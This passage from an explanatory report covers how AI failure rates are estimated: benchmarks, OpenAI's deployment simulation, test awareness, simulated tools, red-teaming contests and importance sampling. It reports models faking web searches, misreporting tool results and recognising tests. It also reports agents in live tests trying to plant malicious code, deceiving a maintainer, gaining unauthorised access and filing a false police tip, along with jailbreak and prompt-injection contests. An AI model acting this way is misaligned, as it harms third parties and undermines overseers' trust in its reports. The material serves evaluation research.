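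Models from different companies differ in far more than their random numbers, so there is even less reason to expect a benchmark tie to hold elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of Epoch's tests, published in November. The two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

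In the October round, the two companies' previous models were close on the index and tied on Epoch's work, so the index was a better guide to that work in October than in the next round. Neither result is very precise. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model that did 60 points worse on three tasks and equally well on the rest would fall 16 points behind.

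A combined index can also hide differences that its component benchmarks show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company that chose a coding model by overall score alone would have picked the weaker one.

The November models ranked in the opposite order on another set of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, but neither helps the council much in deciding which model would give better advice about housing benefit.

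### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain useful because they are cheap and repeatable. A developer can run 1,000 questions after every change to a model, which would be impossible if experts had to spend a day marking each task. Using the same questions each time also makes small differences between versions easier to detect. If a new version scored 92% and the old one 90% on different sets of 1,000 questions, the difference could easily be chance. But if both answered the same set, and the new version fixed 30 errors and introduced ten, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in only about one in 500 comparisons.

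Scores on different tests often rise and fall together. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, closely following the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old test were mostly still the best on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar ones, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from a different hospital.

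The correlation is most useful when the models differ widely in ability and the new tasks require similar skills. A model that scores 90% on benefit questions will probably serve the council better than one that scores 50%. When two models score 98% and 99%, differences in language, missing information or software settings may matter more than the score. Even a perfect correlation would preserve only the models' ranking, and their scores could still fall. The image classifiers that did best on the new test still scored at least 11 points lower than on the old one.

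The correlation is little help in predicting rare failures because it is between average scores, which rare failures barely change. A model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes may also make fewer catastrophic ones, but this is hard to check. Measuring a failure rate of about one in a million with any precision takes perhaps 10 million conversations, enough to see around ten failures. To find out whether benchmark scores predict that rate across 20 models, researchers would need about 200 million conversations. Rare failures may also have causes that a benchmark never tests, such as a payment system timing out mid-transaction.

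### Checks before relying on a score

A reviewer should start with the benchmark's quality. Mantell and Stewart report that in a round of benchmark reviews published in October, Epoch's staff judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not find enough information to judge four others. A reviewer can ask who wrote the questions, when they became public, how the supplier checked for leakage and who marked the answers. If the questions are older than the model and freely available online, a score on new questions of the same kind is much more informative.

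Next, the reviewer should compare the benchmark's questions with those the expected users ask. The council could take a few hundred questions from its phone and email records and sort them by language, topic and completeness. If most of them are incomplete and the benchmark's are not, it can reweight the results or ask the supplier for more tests. For each important group of users, it should ask for the number of questions as well as the score. A system that fails on 30% of Somali questions could still score 100% on a test with only eight of them.

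The tested system should also be the one that residents will use, with the same model version, instructions, search tools, filters, permissions and time allowed for thinking before it answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a developer may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components used in deployment. An approval step that works when an assistant can only draft letters may fail when the assistant can also send them.

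Suppliers sometimes have good reasons to test a different configuration from the one customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares how often several companies' models do things their users did not intend when operating a computer. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic software, without the automatic review and confirmation rules it normally gives its own users. It reports that GPT-6 Astra does even better with its extra protections on. The results are useful for comparing models, but a customer would need separate results for the finished product, especially if the customer's own software replaced those protections.

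Finally, the council could run its own test of the finished assistant by giving it 300 past questions, with personal details removed, and having benefits officers mark the answers. By the rule of three, a run with no serious errors would rule out only failure rates above 1%, but the test would quickly show whether the assistant can handle the way residents write. A developer with millions of past conversations can run a similar test on a much larger scale by replaying them with a new model before releasing it.

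## Replaying real use with a model before release

The simplest way to make test questions realistic is to reuse ones that people have actually asked. In deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, a developer takes conversations that people had with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next answer. The mix of questions is the same as in ordinary use, so the share of bad answers is a direct estimate of the failure rate after release. OpenAI made such estimates before releasing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

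### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, pick user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations. Suppose someone planning a wedding asked about venues, then about caterers, then for the total cost. If the researchers pick the question about cost, they delete everything after it. The new model then answers that question, running in software as close as possible to the live product.

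An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of failure that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any it finds, write grading instructions for each kind, and then stop changing those instructions. A grading model counts the failures, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model. They check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how close the forecasts were.

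Each replay tests a single answer from the new model, and the old model wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation. If the new model would gradually draw a lonely user into dependence over 30 replies, a replay may not show it. To test several turns, the developer would have to simulate the user's replies as well, and early experiments with this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Using the same graders before and after release keeps changes in grading from affecting the rate, but the rates can still be wrong. If a grader misses half the dangerous answers, the forecast can match the later measurement while both are half the true rate. False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 adds 10 failures per 100,000 answers, which is more than the whole measured rate for several of the failures OpenAI tracks. In an ordinary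 test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, outside software built on the models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to, say, a law firm that uploads contracts.

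The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Williams and colleagues mainly compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. In 13 cases across three releases, the real failure rate in one of those nine categories changed by at least 1.5-fold. They report that deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%).

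Three of the six wrong predictions from hard prompts concerned extremist content. The models gave no unsafe answers to those prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction. Without that category, simulation scores nine out of ten and hard prompts seven out of ten. All three of the simulation forecasts about extremism were correct, but they were for rates of about one per 100,000 and so were based on only a handful of cases.

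The failure rate on hard prompts can also rise while the rate in real use falls. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use it fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. Simulation also showed a fall, from 26 to 14 per 100,000.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so even copying the previous model's rates would produce a high correlation.

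The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some excellent ones and some very bad ones. These are rates per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
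| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Overall, simulation predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. If it were no better than using GPT-5.2's rates, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three (*p* = 0.66).

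Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This comparison favors simulation, because the old rate is by definition at least 1.5-fold wrong in every category in the first group, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be. Still, developers most need to know about large changes. Where rates change little, the old rate is hard to beat, and any constant bias in the simulation makes its estimates less accurate.

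Constant bias affects forecasts of direction less, because Williams and colleagues make those by comparing simulations of the new and old models. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14 to 25 and the real rate rose from 18 to 39, so the forecast got the direction right even though both simulated rates were too low.

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. But the April forecasts came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model, and the March forecasts showed no statistically significant advantage over either the old rates (*p* = 0.64) or the hard prompts (*p* = 0.13).

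Williams and colleagues also corrected two mistakes, both of which had made simulation look better. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. With the corrections, simulation estimated rates better than the hard prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but they do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

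OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 500 times a week in a product that gives 100 million answers a week. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming to look for the rarest failures.

### Finding a failure nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 had a habit of opening its web-browsing tool to do a calculation, then behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and regards it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. No earlier model had done it often enough for anyone to notice, so there was no test for it.

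Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed the habit before release. GPT-5.1 produced the failure when it answered the old conversations, so they did not need to contain it already. The habit was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common failure that they already knew existed.

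After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of failure. They calculated that this rules out new failures more common than about one in 35,000 answers. At that rate, 700,000 answers would contain 20 cases on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of failure raises the total chance of missing one to 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every failure that occurs at least ten times, which is a strong assumption when the audit has no description of the failures to look for.

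The method did much worse at forecasting calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Anyone relying on that forecast would have thought the problem was disappearing when it was getting worse.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference in failure rate had to come from the simulation. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's answers to messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. Both runs used the same model and software, so the difference between them came from the conversations.

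The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the live version. They have since corrected that difference.

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If a faulty simulation halves the apparent rate and unrepresentative conversations double it, the forecast will be right. Fixing only the simulation would then make the forecast twice the true rate. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

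Conversations change over time even when the model does not. In a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI updating the model's instructions. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better. Recent conversations help less when a product gains a new ability. If a new assistant can book flights and its predecessor could not, few users will have asked the predecessor to book one.

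### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to the ChatGPT models of the time in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Replaying the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

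In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found an average error of about threefold. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote the replayed messages at least a year before the model existed.

Single estimates are much less reliable than that average suggests. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so an auditor who measures 10 failures per 100,000 answers should allow for a true rate from about one to 110. Errors were far larger for agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed work. WildChat contains little agentic use. Two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

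Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader only raised the average error for misleading behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But errors in detecting concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Anyone can use WildChat, so researchers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers as misaligned. The resulting ranking of models almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

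This could mean that everyday conversations give some indication of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Using a different judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

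### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's work will be checked or scored.

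| Source of the task | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against developers' aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Coding benchmark (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Maths exam (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

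Across all the standard tests, including two more of OpenAI's own, the model recognised 99–100% of the records as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for homework help.

The first column measures how recognisable a test is when someone asks the model directly, not what the model was thinking while it worked. On SWE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.2 recognised every record as a test when asked but never mentioned an alignment test while doing the tasks. The other two columns capture only what the model wrote down, so they would miss any unstated suspicion.

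The effect on behaviour is less certain. Williams and colleagues used monitors to score, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, based on its reasoning and actions. The average was 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward-hacking tests, but below 0.1 in both real and replayed conversations. These scores are another model's interpretation, and they can't establish what GPT-5.2 would have done without thinking about how its work would be checked.

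In 2025, Anthropic tested models by placing them in an invented company and threatening to replace them. The models behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is some evidence that the belief affected their behaviour, but it isn't proof, since the details that make a scenario convincing could also make misbehaviour more tempting.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well and make the product look safer than it is. It may also take risks it would avoid in real use, because it thinks everything around it is fake and nothing it does can hurt anyone.

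### Agents and simulated tools

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can delete a file, send an email or fill in a form without a person acting on its answer. The results depend on systems outside the conversation, so to replay an agent's work exactly, a developer would need to restore every file, website and database to its earlier state. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems is easier and more realistic, but the test could cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

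OpenAI's alternative is to have a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes the response the real system would probably give. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, took over work that GPT-5.4 had originally done, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

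They gave the imitator four aids. It could see what had happened in the original session, so the same command could get the same response, including the same network failure. It had a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run some commands for real. It had a database of past commands and responses, which showed what each tool's output usually looked like. It also had read-only access to some live services.

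To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, nearly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its failure rates were also close to those in the real sessions. OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars".

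A score of 50% means that the judge, GPT-5.4, could not tell the difference, but a newer model might notice things it misses. The record of the original session is also less useful when the new agent does something its predecessor never tried, which is a serious limitation because new kinds of failure fall into this category.

### When tests reach real people

Several tests in 2026 showed what can happen when an agent has live access. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a capable human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

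AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions.

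Nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary users, who would have had the safeguards switched on and would seldom ask for anything like a hacking exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not finish without going beyond the rules. The rule of three requires independent runs, and these were not, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

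A model can also get live access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told during a test that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. That search missed the fourth, from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

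Agents have also done things they shouldn't in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting forms it should not have and working around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

In one of these tests, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police tip form. Claude submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page described no one. Its instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent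 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. According to police records, the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

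Few web pages contain a police tip form, so a tester who checked a few dozen runs by hand would probably have found nothing wrong. A test with live access can produce rare failures, as a released product can, so it needs the same kind of monitoring while it runs.

AISI's researchers repeated the July incident safely with simulated tools. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers separately asked whether attacking would harm a real person, its answer was usually yes. A test made up of such questions would have been falsely reassuring.

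They also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models suspected this much more often, which makes their low rates hard to interpret. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

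GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought its environment was fake. Mythos 5 called its real target simulated during the July incident, and OpenAI has occasionally seen models treat real work inside the company as a simulation.

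AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. It is restricting internet access during its cyber tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Another compromise is to let agents read live websites while a simulator handles anything they try to send. Claude could then still have found the murder page and filled in the form, but Anthropic would have recorded the false tip without the police receiving it.

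## Searching for rare failures on purpose

A developer who replays ordinary conversations would need millions of them to see a failure that occurs once in a million answers. A tester with some idea of what kinds of prompts might trigger the failure can find it much faster by trying those. But such a search does not show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

The medical assistant in the earlier example recommends a dangerous dose in answer to one of every 100 questions about premature babies, which amounts to one in a million conversations overall. A tester who picks conversations at random needs about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who suspects the assistant handles very small patients badly gets the same chance by asking 300 questions about premature babies.

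If three of the pharmacist's 300 questions get dangerous answers, the failure is possible. But how many users it will harm depends on how many people ask about premature babies, which the pharmacist doesn't know. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about a terrain warning on an aircraft. Testers may find a combination of altitude and descent rate that makes the warning sound too late, but a regulator still needs to know how often aircraft meet that combination. A search that finds no failures doesn't give the regulator a failure rate either.

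### Expert teams and automated attacks

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The team starts with the harm a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to how that harm could happen. It therefore examines a model that summarises patient records more closely than the same model in a creative-writing tool.

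The testers play ordinary users as well as criminals. They have posed as distressed people asking a chatbot for help, and have asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses to see which genders it depicted. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker works to get it, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

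Some of the faults were outside the language model. One application had an outdated video-processing component, an ordinary software flaw that could have exposed internal systems. Testing the model alone would not have revealed it. The team also found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually require more access to the model than commercial products allow.

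The published case studies show what kinds of failure a skilled team can find, but not what share of the serious faults it caught. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that when they find a prompt that produces a harmful answer, they may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another.

Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a program that uses models to write variations of a prompt, send them to the product and grade the answers. Testers can run the same prompt many times to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad output. Grading models work well for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but the team still relies on specialists for subjects such as medicine.

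Automated attacks also make it practical to compare a product with and without a safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters that block dangerous scientific information, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. The unprotected model served as a control, showing that the prompts could succeed without the filters. But many of the prompts imitated known attacks, so the test was weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

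### Public contests and bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on a prototype of its filters, then let the public test a later version, which allows a rough comparison of what the two groups found. Both groups looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list.

In the invited bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the public version, which had eight forbidden questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

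The public found something the invited testers had not, but the two groups attacked different systems. The invited testers attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and Anthropic made the filters less strict with such questions before the public test. Members of the public also needed fewer answers, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer counted.

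Even without those differences, the results would be compatible. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing will miss it about 44% of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming a successor system produced no universal jailbreak whose answers were as detailed as an undefended model's on all eight questions. If finding one still took 3,700 hours on average, 1,700 hours of testing would find nothing 63% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the new filters are harder to break.

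These calculations assume that every hour of testing is equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic because some testers are much more skilled than others and people build on what they have already tried. This may be why successes clustered at the end of Anthropic's public test.

Larger contests have focused on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran with sponsors including AISI. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, some unreleased, to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task they tested it on.

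*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which participants attacked AI agents by planting instructions in something the agents read, such as an email. In about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ways to break the models, although some successful attacks were near-copies of one another.

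A success rate of 0.5% does not mean that one in 200 real emails, or even one in 200 malicious ones, would hijack the agent. Dziemian and colleagues gave participants information that real attackers would usually lack, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack. The ranking of models is more informative, since most models had a similar number of attackers.

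In the contest, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that broke weak ones could therefore easily find no failures. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests must keep changing because attackers adapt to each new defence.

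Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week public bounty on agents running in the software customers use. Such a test can show whether a product's filters and permissions stop attacks that work on the model alone.

### Simulations that steer towards a crash

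Engineers who test vehicles and aircraft can automate more of the search, because a simulator can calculate what happens next and detect a collision. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls something the vehicle does not, such as errors in its sensor readings. The program loses points if a run ends without a collision, and the penalty grows with how far the vehicle stayed from one. It also loses points for using improbable errors. Over many runs, it learns which fairly plausible errors lead to a collision.

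Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Corso, Du and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the method tended to find the same types of failure repeatedly, including crashes that no vehicle could have avoided. For example, if a simulated pedestrian jumps out a metre in front of a moving car, testers learn nothing about the car's software from the collision. Adding knowledge about driving to the scoring helped the program find a wider range of failures.

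Until recently, most demonstrations used simple driving software that crashed fairly often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a commercial self-driving truck system, done with support from the truck developer Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor errors distort the truck's estimate of its position.

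The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. By the rule of three, this excludes only crash rates above about one in 670 for this scenario. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Another method, which trains a generative model to produce many different dangerous errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The method that found nine collisions was in some ways more useful. Its collisions were more varied, and the sensor errors behind them were less improbable, while adaptive stress testing kept finding similar crashes. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software, which engineers can try to fix.

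Neither method gives a crash rate for real trucks. Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit on sensor error instead of measuring it on real sensors, and they have not yet checked whether the simulated failures also occur on the road.

### From a biased search back to a failure rate

A tester can sometimes recover the real failure rate from a biased search by using importance sampling. Each failure gets a weight, which is the probability of that input in real use divided by its probability in the search. If the search made an input 100 times as common as it really is, a failure on that input counts as one hundredth of a failure. With *p*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in use and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the search, the estimate after *n* tests is:

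failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the tests that failed

For the medical assistant, suppose a tester asks 2,000 questions and makes half of them about premature babies.

| Type of question | Share in real use | Share in the search | Weight | Questions asked | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature babies | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.002 |
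| Everything else | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant failed on ten of the 2,000 questions, or one in 200. The weighted total of these failures is only 0.002, and dividing it by 2,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would almost certainly have contained no failures.

This estimate is reliable only if the assistant is safe on everything else. A single failure among the other 1,000 questions would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. Even if the tester sees no failures there, the failure rate on those questions could still be as high as about three in 1,000, so the assistant could have a much more common fault that the tester never thought to look for.

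Driving researchers who used this method needed much less simulation. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018) estimated crash probabilities on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than with random runs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023) achieved a much larger speedup by training the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and make dangerous moves at selected moments.

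In ordinary simulated traffic, Feng and colleagues' test car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs of 400 metres each. Among the trained cars, it crashed about 3.2 times in 1,000 runs, roughly 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the experiment's precision. The team needed an average of 91,000 runs with the trained cars to reach a precision that would have taken 190 million ordinary runs, about 2,100 times as many.

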